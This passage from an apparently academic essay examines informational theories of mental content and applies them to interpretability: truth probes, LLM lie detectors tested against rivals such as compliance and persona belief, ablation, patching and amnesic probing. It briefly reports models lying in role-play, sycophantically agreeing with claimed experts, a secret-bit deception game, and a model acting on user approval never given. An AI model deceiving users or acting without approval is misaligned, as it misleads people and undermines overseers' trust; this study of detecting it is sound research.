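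The inequality on the left compares possible objects of the state. A dog state represents dogs partly because dogs trigger it more reliably than wolves or fat cats do. The inequality on the right compares states. Dogs may also trigger a mammal state very reliably, but the dog state is better evidence of a dog. (In another paper, *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?*, Sebastián and Artiga note that Usher may have meant the two inequalities to define separate kinds of content.)

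Usher's comparison of objects allows for many errors. Suppose an animal's alarm state occurs for 90% of hawks and 10% of pigeons, and the animal sees 99 pigeons for every hawk. Pigeons then cause about 92% of the alarms. The alarm still represents hawks under Usher's comparison, because a hawk is nine times as likely as a pigeon to set it off. Neither Dretske's definition nor a rule that picks whatever is most often present could give this result.

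Eliasmith reaches a similar rule from a criticism of neuroscience. Experimenters usually show an animal a known stimulus and record the response, which gives them P(r|s). He calls this the observer's perspective. The animal has to work out the stimulus from the response, which requires P(s|r), and he thinks researchers have neglected this perspective. Under his *statistical dependence hypothesis*, which uses both perspectives, a state's content comes from the set of causally related events that has the highest statistical dependence with it under all stimulus conditions. The causal requirement excludes pairs like R and the printed label, which are related only by a common cause. In a chapter on neurosemantics, Eliasmith (2005) adds that content also depends on how later neurons decode the state, and so on the system itself as well as its correlations with the world.

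### Content as a list of changes in probability

Brian Skyrms, a philosopher who studies how signals evolve, doesn't pick a single winner. In his book *Signals* (2010), a signal's content is everything it does to the probabilities. Isaac (2017), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, defends the same idea as a theory of natural meaning, the sense in which smoke means fire. For an event e and a list of other events e₁, e₂ and so on, the content is

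$$\left\langle \log_2 \frac{P(e_1 \mid e)}{P(e_1)},\ \log_2 \frac{P(e_2 \mid e)}{P(e_2)},\ \dots \right\rangle$$

Each entry is positive if e makes the event more probable, negative if it makes it less probable and zero if it makes no difference. Isaac traces this measure to Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, where the aim was to work out the settings of the Enigma machine from intercepted text. Here is the list for R when it is on:

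| Event | Probability beforehand | Probability when R is on | Change (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable verdict | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.85 |
| Unfavourable verdict | 0.5 | 0.1 | −2.32 |
| Exclamation mark | 0.5 | 1 | +1 |
| No exclamation mark | 0.5 | 0 | −∞ |
| Model prints "favourable" | 0.5 | 0.86 | +0.78 |
| Model prints "unfavourable" | 0.5 | 0.14 | −1.84 |

When R is off, the numbers within each pair swap places, so the list distinguishes R's two states. This is an advance on measures that give "the door is locked" and "the door is not locked" the same number. A total number of bits can't distinguish the states because it is an average of the list's entries and, as Isaac puts it, averaging erases the particular content. For example, weighting the two verdict entries by their new probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or 0.531 bits, the mutual information between R and the verdict.

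Isaac also offers evidence that such lists capture something about meaning. John Bullinaria and Joseph Levy built a list for each word, recording how much it raises or lowers the probability of every other word appearing nearby. They tested several kinds of list on tasks such as choosing synonyms. The best was Isaac's list with its negative entries replaced by zeros. The unmodified version did worst, which Isaac attributes to negative entries being unreliable when text is limited. Isaac cautions that the lists describe what words indicate about each other, not what they mean about the world. The same caution applies to Barenholtz's pain direction, which comes from word vectors of this general kind.

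But the entries are symmetric, like mutual information, so they don't identify the vehicle. A favourable verdict raises the probability that R is on by the same 0.85 bits. Isaac replies that a sign has a list as its content, while the list isn't a sign and so doesn't mean the sign. That is true, but on this account the verdict is still as much a sign of R as R is of the verdict. Isaac accepts this, saying that fire can be a sign of smoke to someone looking through the window of a fire door, and that events divide into signs and things signified only once some organism uses them that way.

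The list also doesn't give R a single content in the ordinary sense, because R makes a favourable verdict, an exclamation mark and a favourable label all more probable. To get an ordinary proposition, Skyrms looks at which events a signal rules out. The only event in the table that R rules out is the absence of an exclamation mark, so the proposition is again that there is an exclamation mark. In a real system, few probabilities reach zero, so a signal would rule out almost nothing.

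### Bees and droneflies

Artiga and Sebastián raise four objections to theories that choose content by the strongest correlation. One involves the dronefly, a harmless insect that has evolved to look like a honeybee. Suppose a predator has a brain state that makes it leave bees alone. Bees and droneflies each trigger the state 60% of the time, but 40% of these insects are bees and 60% are droneflies. By Bayes' rule,

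$$P(\text{dronefly} \mid \text{state}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.6}{0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.36}{0.60} = 0.6$$

The predator's state usually occurs when a dronefly is present. Artiga and Sebastián argue that the state still means "bee", or "dangerous animal", because otherwise it would be hard to explain why the predator refuses to eat a harmless dronefly.

Usher's theory can't give this answer. Both insects trigger the state equally reliably, so the state represents neither. If bees triggered it only 59% of the time, then on that comparison it would represent droneflies. This could happen in nature, because once droneflies are common, looking like a bee offers less protection and bees might evolve to look different. The lists of Skyrms and Isaac can't single out bees either. If half the insects the predator meets are other kinds that never trigger the state, the state doubles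 the probability of a bee and that of a dronefly, so each gets +1 bit.

Usher's comparison fails when the wrong object triggers the state at least as reliably as the right one. Frequent error alone doesn't make it fail, since it handled the false alarms about pigeons, which were far more frequent. Artiga and Sebastián also object that killing some bees could change the content of an animal's state. That is a fair criticism of any rule that picks the most probable object given the state, but it doesn't affect Usher's comparison of objects, because killing half the bees would leave both likelihoods at 0.6.

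Successful imitation may matter more for language models than for most animals. An attacker can write text that looks exactly like authorisation from a user. If the imitation activates a state as reliably as real authorisation does, these theories can't describe the model as mistaking the imitation for the real thing.

### Contents too close to the sensor

Another objection is that a state usually correlates most strongly with something too close to it in the causal chain. Neuroscientists say that the fusiform face area, a part of the brain, represents faces. But a face affects that area only through earlier activity in the visual system, and the area probably correlates better with that activity than with faces. The rule would then make the area represent that earlier brain activity instead of faces.

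Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, turn this suspicion into a proof. Suppose a face X causes an earlier brain pattern Y, which causes the state T, and X affects T only through Y. Then

$$P(T \mid X) = P(T \mid Y)\,P(Y \mid X) + P(T \mid \text{not } Y)\,P(\text{not } Y \mid X)$$

This is a weighted average of the chance of T with the pattern and the chance without it. The pattern makes T more probable, so the average is below P(T|Y) unless a face always produces the pattern. For example, if faces produce the pattern 90% of the time, and the state occurs 95% of the time with the pattern and 5% without it, then the state occurs only 86% of the time with a face. Similarly, the data processing inequality implies that the state's average mutual information with faces is no greater than with the pattern.

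In the film-review model, the chain runs from the verdict to the wording to Q to the printed label. These are the candidates for what Q represents when it is on:

| Candidate | Probability that Q is on, given the candidate | Probability of the candidate, given that Q is on |
|---|---|---|
| Exclamation mark | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Favourable verdict | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Model prints "favourable" | 1 | 1 |

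Q shares more information with the label (1 bit) than with the verdict (0.714 bits). Q is also better evidence than R of what the model will print, so both of Usher's inequalities hold. The rule therefore implies that Q represents the model's own output, not whether the review is favourable.

One can exclude the label on the grounds that Q causes it. Usher describes a state's content in terms of what is most likely to have caused the state, and an effect of the state can't have caused it. But the wording that turns Q on is a cause, and it also has a probability of 1 in both columns, so the verdict is chosen as the content only if nobody lists the wording as a candidate.

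This criterion gives an even less useful result for a whole language-model activation. Where the injectivity theorem holds, no property of the text can correlate with a layer's activations more strongly than the exact text does. If the strongest correlation determined content, every layer would represent the exact prompt and nothing more general.

Sebastián and Artiga argue that such theories also don't clearly distinguish a state that is about another representation from a state that another representation merely causes. This matters in a network, where earlier activations cause all the later ones. A model monitors its own internal states only if some of its activations are about others. A strong correlation between two activations doesn't establish this, because ordinary processing also produces strong correlations.

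Roche and Sober looked for a formula that avoids the problem, examining eight basic rules and 240 combinations of them. Some can choose "dog" over "dog or fox", and some can choose the dog over the image on the retina, but none of them can do both. Choosing whatever is most probable given the state can choose the dog over the retinal image, but it always favours "dog or fox" over "dog". They also tried a rule that uses average mutual information to choose a set of alternatives and then picks the best member, but it too favours causes that are too close to the state. They found one measure that passes both tests, which subtracts the square of a candidate's prior probability from the square of its probability given the state. They don't claim that it is correct, and it fails a more demanding version of the "dog or fox" test, in which both dogs and foxes make the state more probable. Still,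 they conclude that philosophers should keep looking, since defects in particular theories don't refute a whole research programme.

### Shared contents, and states that represent nothing

Requiring a single winner causes trouble when one state represents several things or several states represent the same thing. Some pairs of surfaces reflect different mixtures of light but have exactly the same effect on the eye, so a brain state for their colour presumably represents both. Under Usher's rule, the state represents only one of them if that surface triggers it even slightly more often. Visual and auditory areas may both represent the path of a moving object, but under the rule only the area that is better evidence of the path represents it.

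Adding another unit to the film-review model shows how strange this is. Suppose the new unit matches the verdict 96% of the time and isn't connected to anything else. Q would no longer be the best evidence of the verdict, so it could no longer represent the verdict, even though nothing about Q or its effects had changed.

The philosopher Robert Rupert, who has a similar theory, suggests that a state can mean several objects if they trigger it about equally often and far more often than anything else does. This helps with the colours. But bees and droneflies also trigger the predator's state equally often, so the state would mean "bee or dronefly" and never be wrong. The probabilities are the same whether a state is ambiguous or its owner regularly confuses two things.

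The last and most general objection is that these theories may explain why a state represents one thing and not another, but they don't explain why it represents anything. Almost everything carries information about its causes and effects, but most things aren't representations. R correlates perfectly with exclamation marks, so the theories give it a content even though the model never uses R. Isaac acknowledges that his theory assigns contents to all correlated events, and regards this as an advantage in a theory of natural meaning. He may well be right about natural meaning, but researchers who say that a network represents something usually mean more than correlation.

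### How far the replies go

Defenders can accept the revised contents. Perhaps the predator's state means "dronefly" or, more plausibly, "bee-looking thing". Rupert seems willing to say something like this about females whose mate-choosing state correlates better with males of another species than with males of their own. The reply works well for simple detectors such as R, which means "exclamation mark". A researcher who thought R meant "favourable" should change the label.

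Accepting revised contents works less well for states that are supposed to be about more than appearances. As Artiga and Sebastián point out, people can think about bees, not only bee-looking things, even if most of the insects they call bees are droneflies. It would also undo Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.1 represented an approval that the user never gave. If the activation meant only that the text had features that usually accompany approval, it might well have been true, and the model wouldn't have been mistaken.

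Another reply, from Rupert, restricts the candidates to *natural kinds*, such as species and chemical substances. A state represents the kind that triggers it most efficiently, meaning in the largest share of encounters. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one kind triggers a state in four of six encounters, a second in three of three and a third in one of four. The state represents the second kind, although the first triggered it more often in total. The restriction rules out "dog or fox at a distance", and perhaps images on the retina. But photons and types of neural activity may also be natural kinds on Rupert's broad definition. If they aren't, no state could represent them. A user's approval and a film review's verdict are also doubtful natural kinds.

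Eliasmith would exclude anything that the system's own computations link to the state. This rule removes earlier brain activity, but not light or "face-looking thing", and it gives the wrong content for states that really are about the body or the brain. Many philosophers define computation as the processing of representations, so we might also have to know which states are representations before we could apply the rule.

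Researchers who study language models routinely restrict the candidate contents, usually without a theory. Sofroniew and colleagues began with a list of 171 emotions, so they assigned only emotions to their directions. With a fixed list, the strongest correlation is a reasonable way to choose between "afraid" and "angry", and well-chosen controls make the choice more informative. But the strongest correlation is not evidence that the right content was on the list. Choosing from a fixed list is probably the best practical use of these theories, though the list comes from people who already understand the candidates.

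Isaac replies that smoke from damp grass doesn't misrepresent anything when there is no fire, because it conveys only that fire has become more probable, which is true. Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Skyrms calls the signal a kind of half-truth, since it raises the probability of both a mate and a predator. Isaac argues that even this isn't strictly an error, because both changes match the actual frequencies. On his view, a real mismatch requires the underlying probabilities to change. Shannon's theory assumes a source with constant statistics, and Isaac suggests that a signal may misrepresent when those statistics change.

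Suppose the film-review model moves to a website where people use exclamation marks sarcastically, in 30% of favourable reviews and 60% of unfavourable ones. When R is on, the probability of a favourable verdict is now one in three. The correct entry is −0.58 bits, but the list from the old site has +0.85. If R keeps its old content, it now misrepresents the probabilities. Engineers have good reason to look for this kind of failure when they use a model on new data.

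But this error depends on the website and not on the individual review, so it isn't the kind we usually mean. R was never in error on the old site, even when it was on for an unfavourable review, but on the new site it is in error every time it is on, even when the review is favourable. Anthropic's claim, by contrast, was about one session in which the user had not approved a particular step.

Isaac's account also has to explain why R keeps its old content. If the current frequencies fix the content, the move to the new site changed what R means, and R is still correct. We could say that the frequencies during training fix it, but this brings back Dretske's learning period and needs a justification that the frequencies don't provide. Isaac leaves a full account of error to future work. Usher, in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, says that statistical relations, together with how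 well a system categorises things, can explain misrepresentation without appealing to what a state is for. Artiga and Sebastián think that theories of content probably do need a notion of function, because the same correlations can hold whether a predator's state is there to detect bees or anything that looks like a bee.

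## Separating a property from others that go with it

Choosing content by the strongest correlation works best with a short list of candidates drawn up in advance. Experimenters similarly pick a property, think of others that could produce the same result, and design inputs to tell them apart. Pohl and colleagues propose measures for this, meant to organise what neuroscientists already do, not to replace their statistical methods.

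### Holding the other property fixed

Call the property of interest s, the state r, and some other property n. The two ratios from earlier, sensitivity ($I(s;r)/H(s)$) and specificity ($I(s;r)/H(r)$), involve only s and r. The other measures bring in n:

| Measure | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | $1 - I(n;r \mid s)/H(r \mid s)$ | how little the state depends on the other property, once s is fixed |
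| Conditional sensitivity | $I(s;r \mid n)/H(s \mid n)$ | sensitivity to s among inputs that have the same n |
| Conditional specificity | $I(s;r \mid n)/H(r \mid n)$ | specificity to s among inputs that have the same n |

All five quantities range from 0 to 1. (The "sensitivity" and "specificity" of medical tests are different quantities.) In a typical finding of invariance, some cells in a monkey's visual system respond to an object's category in the same way when the object is turned. As an example of conditional sensitivity, Pohl and colleagues cite a brain response to the number of dots in a cloud. The response still carries information about the number when the dots' density, shape and total area stay the same.

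A state can represent a property without being perfectly sensitive to it. Someone who is bad at recognising trees may often represent a tree as a beech when it isn't one. That state has low sensitivity to tree species, but it may still be more sensitive to species than to any other property.

In the film-review model, let s be the verdict and n the exclamation mark. Unit R copies the exclamation mark, and unit Q responds to the wording and determines the label:

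| Measure | R | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to the verdict | 0.531 | 0.714 |
| Specificity to the verdict | 0.531 | 0.714 |
| Invariance to the exclamation mark | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional sensitivity, given the exclamation mark | 0 | 0.635 |

Once we know whether a review has an exclamation mark, 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the verdict remain. R only copies the exclamation mark, so it removes none of this uncertainty, and its conditional sensitivity is 0/0.469 = 0. Q removes 0.298 bits, or 63.5%. For invariance, we fix the verdict instead. Among favourable reviews, R still varies, and the exclamation mark accounts for all of that variation, whereas Q's errors are unrelated to exclamation marks. R passed the random-label control, but conditional sensitivity shows that it doesn't track the verdict itself.

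### The list of properties and the choice of inputs

This only works if the researcher thinks to include exclamation marks. Otherwise she would report a sensitivity of 0.531 and stop there. Pohl and colleagues stress that all their measures depend on which properties the analysis includes, and that the measures can mislead when the analysis leaves out a relevant one.

We can also hold too much fixed. Suppose we add the wording that Q responds to. Q copies the wording exactly, so once the wording is fixed, Q gives no further information about the verdict and its conditional sensitivity falls to 0, just like R's. If we fix the entire text of the review, the activations can't vary, because the network computes them from the text. Every activation then has a conditional sensitivity of 0 to any property that the text leaves uncertain. For a property that the text settles, the measure is undefined,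 because no uncertainty remains. The measures don't determine which properties are rivals and which are the means by which the state detects its object, so a researcher has to decide.

The scores also depend on the inputs. On the website where people use exclamation marks sarcastically, R's sensitivity to the verdict is 0.067 instead of 0.531, although R hasn't changed. In a test set where exclamation marks are equally common in both kinds of review, it is 0. If every favourable review had an exclamation mark and no unfavourable one did, knowing whether a review had one would leave no uncertainty about the verdict. Conditional sensitivity would then be undefined (0/0), because the data would contain no review with one property but not the other.

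For language models, these measures suit a single unit or the score along one direction better than a whole layer, because where the injectivity theorem holds, a layer is exactly as sensitive to any property as the text is. Most of the relevant experiments on language models train a probe on one set of inputs and test it on another where the property and those that usually accompany it no longer go together. They don't calculate these ratios.

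### Truth probes and the word "not"

Researchers have tested truth in this way more thoroughly than most properties. A *truth probe* predicts from an activation whether a statement is true. A working probe might reveal when a model outputs a statement that it internally represents as false. But many other properties go with truth. True sentences are more widely believed than false ones, more common in textbooks and usually more probable as text.

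Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's method. They ran true and false statements on seven topics through Meta's 60-layer LLaMA 30b model and trained small neural networks as probes on the activations near the end of each statement. They trained each probe on six topics and tested it on the seventh. Accuracy on the seventh topic was 69 to 97%, depending on the topic and layer, so what the probes detected carried over between topics.

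They then negated some of the statements about science and companies, for example turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. Levinstein and Herrmann also tried wider training, which added the original statements on the tested topic and negated statements on the other one:

| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
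|---|---|---|---|
| Science, original | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Science, negated | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Science, negated, after wider training | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies, original | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Companies, negated | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| Companies, negated, after wider training | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

Five of the six initial scores on negated statements are worse than guessing. This is more informative than a score of 50%, because it suggests that the probes were tracking something that correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. One such property could be how well the words fit together. "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" fit together well with or without "not", so a probe that responded to fit would be right about the original sentence and wrong about its negation.

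Levinstein and Herrmann also tested *Contrast-Consistent Search*, a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs of a statement and its negation, and requires only that the two probabilities add up to about 1 and aren't both near one half. The probes met both requirements almost perfectly but were only 50 to 57% accurate. In the last layer, they gave plain statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so they had learned to detect the word "not".

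Logically, consistency can't be enough, because a probe can be perfectly consistent about something that isn't truth. The probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is always 1. The same holds if we replace "commonly believed" with any other property.

### Later results on negation, topic and phrasing

Later studies have looked for the cause of the failure in the model, the layer and the training data. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the failure to the model. They trained four types of probe on plain statements and tested them on negated ones, for six topics and eight Llama models. The probes generalised on none of the topics with Llama-2-7B, on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the most capable model. They counted any AUROC above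 0.5 as success, which is a low bar, but the trend is fairly clear. The direction comes from training. On one topic, every type of probe had an AUROC of 1.0 with the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.50 to 0.58 with random weights.

The choice of layer matters too. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, 2026) trained a linear probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using statements like "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of this kind. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they ranked almost all false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers generalised well to these statements. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (*Truth is universal*, 2024) had reported that truth occupies two directions, one that reverses under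 negation and one that doesn't. Poulis and colleagues found that the reversing direction dominates in early layers, the two are about equal at layer 12, the layer used in the earlier study, and the stable direction dominates later. This doesn't easily explain the failures Levinstein and Herrmann reported, which occurred in the last few layers of an older model and fit Bao and colleagues' explanation better.

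Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained a new probe on each altered version of a set of statements. This tests whether true and false statements can still be separated at all, rather than whether one direction works for both the original and altered versions. Negation didn't make them harder to separate when the training data for their neural-network probe included negated statements. They conclude that the earlier failure lay in the trained probe and not in the model's activations. But typos, unusual word order and translation into French or Spanish all made true and false statements harder to separate, even for questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. Haller and colleagues take this as evidence that models represent knowledge in a shallow way. Another possible explanation is that the models didn't fully understand some of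 the altered sentences, which could make true and false statements harder to separate even if the models represented truth very well.

Phrasing and context can change the results without making a sentence any harder to read. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the best direction for simple facts in the early and middle layers became almost unrelated to the one found without the question. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) placed affirmed or negated premises before a statement to test whether probes assign truth values coherently. It argues that a probe that assigns them incoherently hasn't revealed what the model judges to be true.

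Statements that need several steps of reasoning are even harder. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on claims about two cities, such as whether exactly two cities on a list are in France. Its AUROC was only 0.57 on similar claims about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city claims reached 0.82. The activations therefore carried usable information about whether the five-city claims were true, but not along the direction that worked for the two-city claims.

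*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) covers five kinds of truth: by definition, by observation, by logic, in fiction and in ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But such probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In one, the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement violates the user's expectations.

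A probe trained on all the data together did well on every dataset. Ying and colleagues infer that a general direction exists and that training on a single kind of truth fails to find it. They are right that failure to transfer doesn't prove there is no general direction. But in the dishonest-person data, they label true statements as lies because these defy what the user asked for. A direction that fits both these labels and those for ordinary facts must respond to something about the request, not just to literal truth.

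### Testing truth against named rivals

When a probe fails on new statements, the failure alone doesn't show what it was tracking instead. After finding that many earlier probes failed when models play a role, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, named three possible rivals and built a dataset for each in which the rival goes against truth:

- *Likelihood.* The prompt shows questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so the model expects another wrong answer.
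- *Persona belief.* The model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, and who may or may not say so.
- *Compliance.* The prompt asks for the answer in square brackets. The wrong answer is in square brackets and the correct one isn't.

Reversing a correlation is a more revealing test than removing it. If truth and compliance are unrelated in the data, a probe that tracks compliance has an AUROC of about 0.5 for truth, as does a probe that tracks nothing. If the correlation is reversed, the compliance probe's AUROC falls towards 0.

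For the role-play test, models answered factual questions while playing one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and again as an ordinary assistant. In the original data, every false answer follows a character prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt, so a probe could score perfectly by recognising the prompt. To prevent this, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the same character prompt, which amounts to measuring sensitivity to truth with the prompt held fixed. These are the AUROCs in Llama 3.3 70B for four of the earlier probes and a new one:

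| Training data for the probe | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance | Role-play, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and negated facts, in chat format | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 | 0.885 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 | 0.819 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.901 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 | 0.328 |
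| New probe | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 |

Four earlier probes do badly on compliance. Three almost always rate a wrong answer that follows the formatting instruction as more truthful than a correct answer that breaks it. Another earlier probe scored 0.956 on compliance but 0.000 on persona belief. "Did you lie?" shows why the prompt has to be the same for both answers. Its AUROC was 0.901 when each answer came after its own prompt, and 0.328 when both came after the character prompt.

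Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on plain facts, negated facts, and questions with a system prompt that requires the wrong answer. In the last group, the true answer is neither the compliant one nor the likely one, so the perfect scores on those tests are unsurprising, as the researchers acknowledge. The role-play score is better evidence because the training data contained no characters of that kind.

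### Rivals that nobody listed

If a probe passes these tests, a researcher can conclude that, on inputs like the ones tested, the direction tracks truth better than it tracks likelihood, persona belief or compliance. That is a much stronger result than high accuracy on plain facts, but some other property might still fit as well as truth or better. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests but had an AUROC of 0.171 on role-play with the same prompt. Some property other than likelihood, persona belief and compliance was presumably responsible, and von Klinski and colleagues expect that there are many more. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) similarly acknowledges that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

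If two properties agree throughout the test data, adding more data of the same kind doesn't show which one a probe tracks. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, set up a game in which a model should tell a secret bit to an ally and its opposite to a rival player. With allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe trained on those trials could be tracking either. In one setting, two probes were both 100% accurate with allies, but on the same trials with rival players, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. When the two properties always agree, as they do with allies, conditional sensitivity is 0/0.

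Some of the agreement comes from how researchers define truth. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong, because they wanted cases where the model demonstrably knows the answer. In their data, "true" and "what the assistant would normally say" always coincide, so a probe's score can't show which of the two it tracks.

Levinstein and Herrmann give a more general reason to expect this. People have to label the statements used to train or test a truth probe, so they choose statements they are sure are true or false. "True and easy to verify" then fits the labels as well as "true" does, and so does "true, or believed by most Westerners", which is a case of the disjunction problem. Better data can rule out some of these alternatives. Adding statements that most people wrongly believe, for example, would separate truth from common belief. But no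 labelled data can separate "true" from "believed by the people who wrote the labels", because the two differ only where the labels are wrong, and there a probe that tracked the truth would be marked wrong.

Even a direction that outperformed every rival might play no part in what the model does. Pohl and colleagues treat use as a separate matter, which they call functionality, and hold that it requires causal evidence. Some models do carry information about truth that they fail to use. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared probes with models' own answers about whether plain and negated statements were true, in six open base models and the versions their developers had trained further as assistants. The probes were perfect or nearly so in every model, but several of the base models answered poorly.

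## Testing whether the model uses the information

A property can be decodable from an activation without affecting what the model does. Where the injectivity theorem holds, every layer carries complete information about every property that the text determines, including properties irrelevant to the task. Information about a property may also remain after an earlier layer has used it. Or the property may only correlate with something the model does use, as exclamation marks do with favourable wording. A probe can be just as accurate in these cases as when the model relies on the property. Researchers tell the cases apart by changing the activation and observing the effect on the output.

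### Harding's criterion

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out what such a test must establish. The model is treated as two parts divided at the activation. The upstream part computes the activation from the input, and the downstream part computes the output from the activation. The activation represents a property only if the downstream part uses the information about that property and the activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent it.

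The use criterion is counterfactual. The model uses information about a property if its output would get worse after an intervention that reduced the information the downstream part decodes about that property and left the activation otherwise unchanged.

Mutual information describes a whole set of activations, so Harding needs another measure for a single one. Take a probe g that predicts the property well. For an activation h, it outputs a list of probabilities, g(h). The less uncertain these probabilities are, the more information h carries relative to that probe, whether or not the prediction is right. An intervention a, which turns h into a(h), lowers the information if

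$$H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))$$

For example, the probe's prediction might go from 95% favourable, an entropy of 0.286 bits, to 70% favourable, or 0.881 bits.

But nobody knows how the downstream part decodes the property. If it does so differently from a given probe, an intervention that disrupts the probe's decoding may leave the model unaffected, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the information. Harding's *ablate condition* therefore requires the inequality to hold for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the downstream part. The model's design narrows these down; if the downstream part is linear, for instance, only linear probes count. Harding leaves open exactly which probes belong in the set.

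The opposite mistake is also possible, because the same list of numbers carries information about many properties. In Harding's example, BERT has to choose between "waves" and "wave" after "The man with the children". Suppose a researcher removes the information about which nouns are singular, and BERT no longer prefers "waves". This looks like proof that BERT used the information. But if the intervention also scrambled the information about the sentence's grammatical structure, that could be what confused BERT. The *control condition* therefore requires that, for every other property Y and every plausible probe for it, the predictions stay nearly the same:

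$$D_{KL}\big(g_Y(h)\,\|\,g_Y(a(h))\big) \approx 0$$

The model uses the information on a given input if an intervention that meets both conditions makes its output worse.

Suppose the film-review model's units can also take a value halfway between on and off, which gives a probe no information about the verdict. Setting R to this value doesn't change any labels, so the model doesn't use R's information about the verdict. Setting Q to this value leaves the output unit with nothing to copy. If the output unit then picks a label at random, the model's accuracy falls from 95% to 50%.

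No experiment can check every probe and every property. Harding suggests training several probes for each property, controlling for the properties that appear in rival explanations, and keeping the change to the activation small. Experiments then meet the conditions to varying degrees. Sometimes no intervention can separate two properties. Setting R halfway removes its information about both exclamation marks and the verdict, so even in a model that did use R, this test couldn't show which of the two mattered. Harding accepts that in some cases like this there may be no fact about which property the state represents.

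### Ablation and activation patching

Two kinds of intervention are common in practice. *Ablation* removes something. A researcher can set a whole component to zero, or remove only what the activation has along one direction. If v is a direction of length 1, the ablated activation is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

For example, let h be (2, 1) and v be (0.6, 0.8). The score of h along v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a score of 0. Every activation treated this way scores 0 along v, so a linear probe that relies on v alone gives the same answer for all of them.

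*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the model into another. The researcher records the model's activations on a source input, then runs the model on a target input, replacing the activation at a chosen layer and token with the one from the source run. If the output moves towards the source's answer, the copied activation influences that answer. Unlike ablation, which tests whether the model can do without something, patching tests whether changing this one activation is enough to change the answer.

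An advantage of patching is that the model itself produced the new activation. However, patching changes every property on which the two inputs differ, so it meets the control condition only if they differ in nothing but the property of interest. Such pairs are easy to write for a pronoun's gender but much harder to write for most other properties. Harding points out that the method also assumes the model represented the source input correctly.

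### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used ablation to compare what can be decoded from BERT with what BERT uses to predict words. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from the final activations, removed the directions it used, and trained another classifier on what was left. They repeated this until a new classifier's accuracy was within about a percentage point of always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the resulting activations to BERT's word-prediction step. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly in this version of the task, where it could see the word it had to predict.

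| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place, etc.) | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
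| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes for phrase boundaries beat guessing by about 25 points, but removing the boundary information did not lower the model's word accuracy. The probe for types of name beat guessing by only 7 points, yet removing that information lowered word accuracy by 11 points. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the drop in word accuracy, although six is a very small sample.

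The damage was also what one would expect from removing part-of-speech information. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". When the word to be predicted was hidden, accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on words like "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns.

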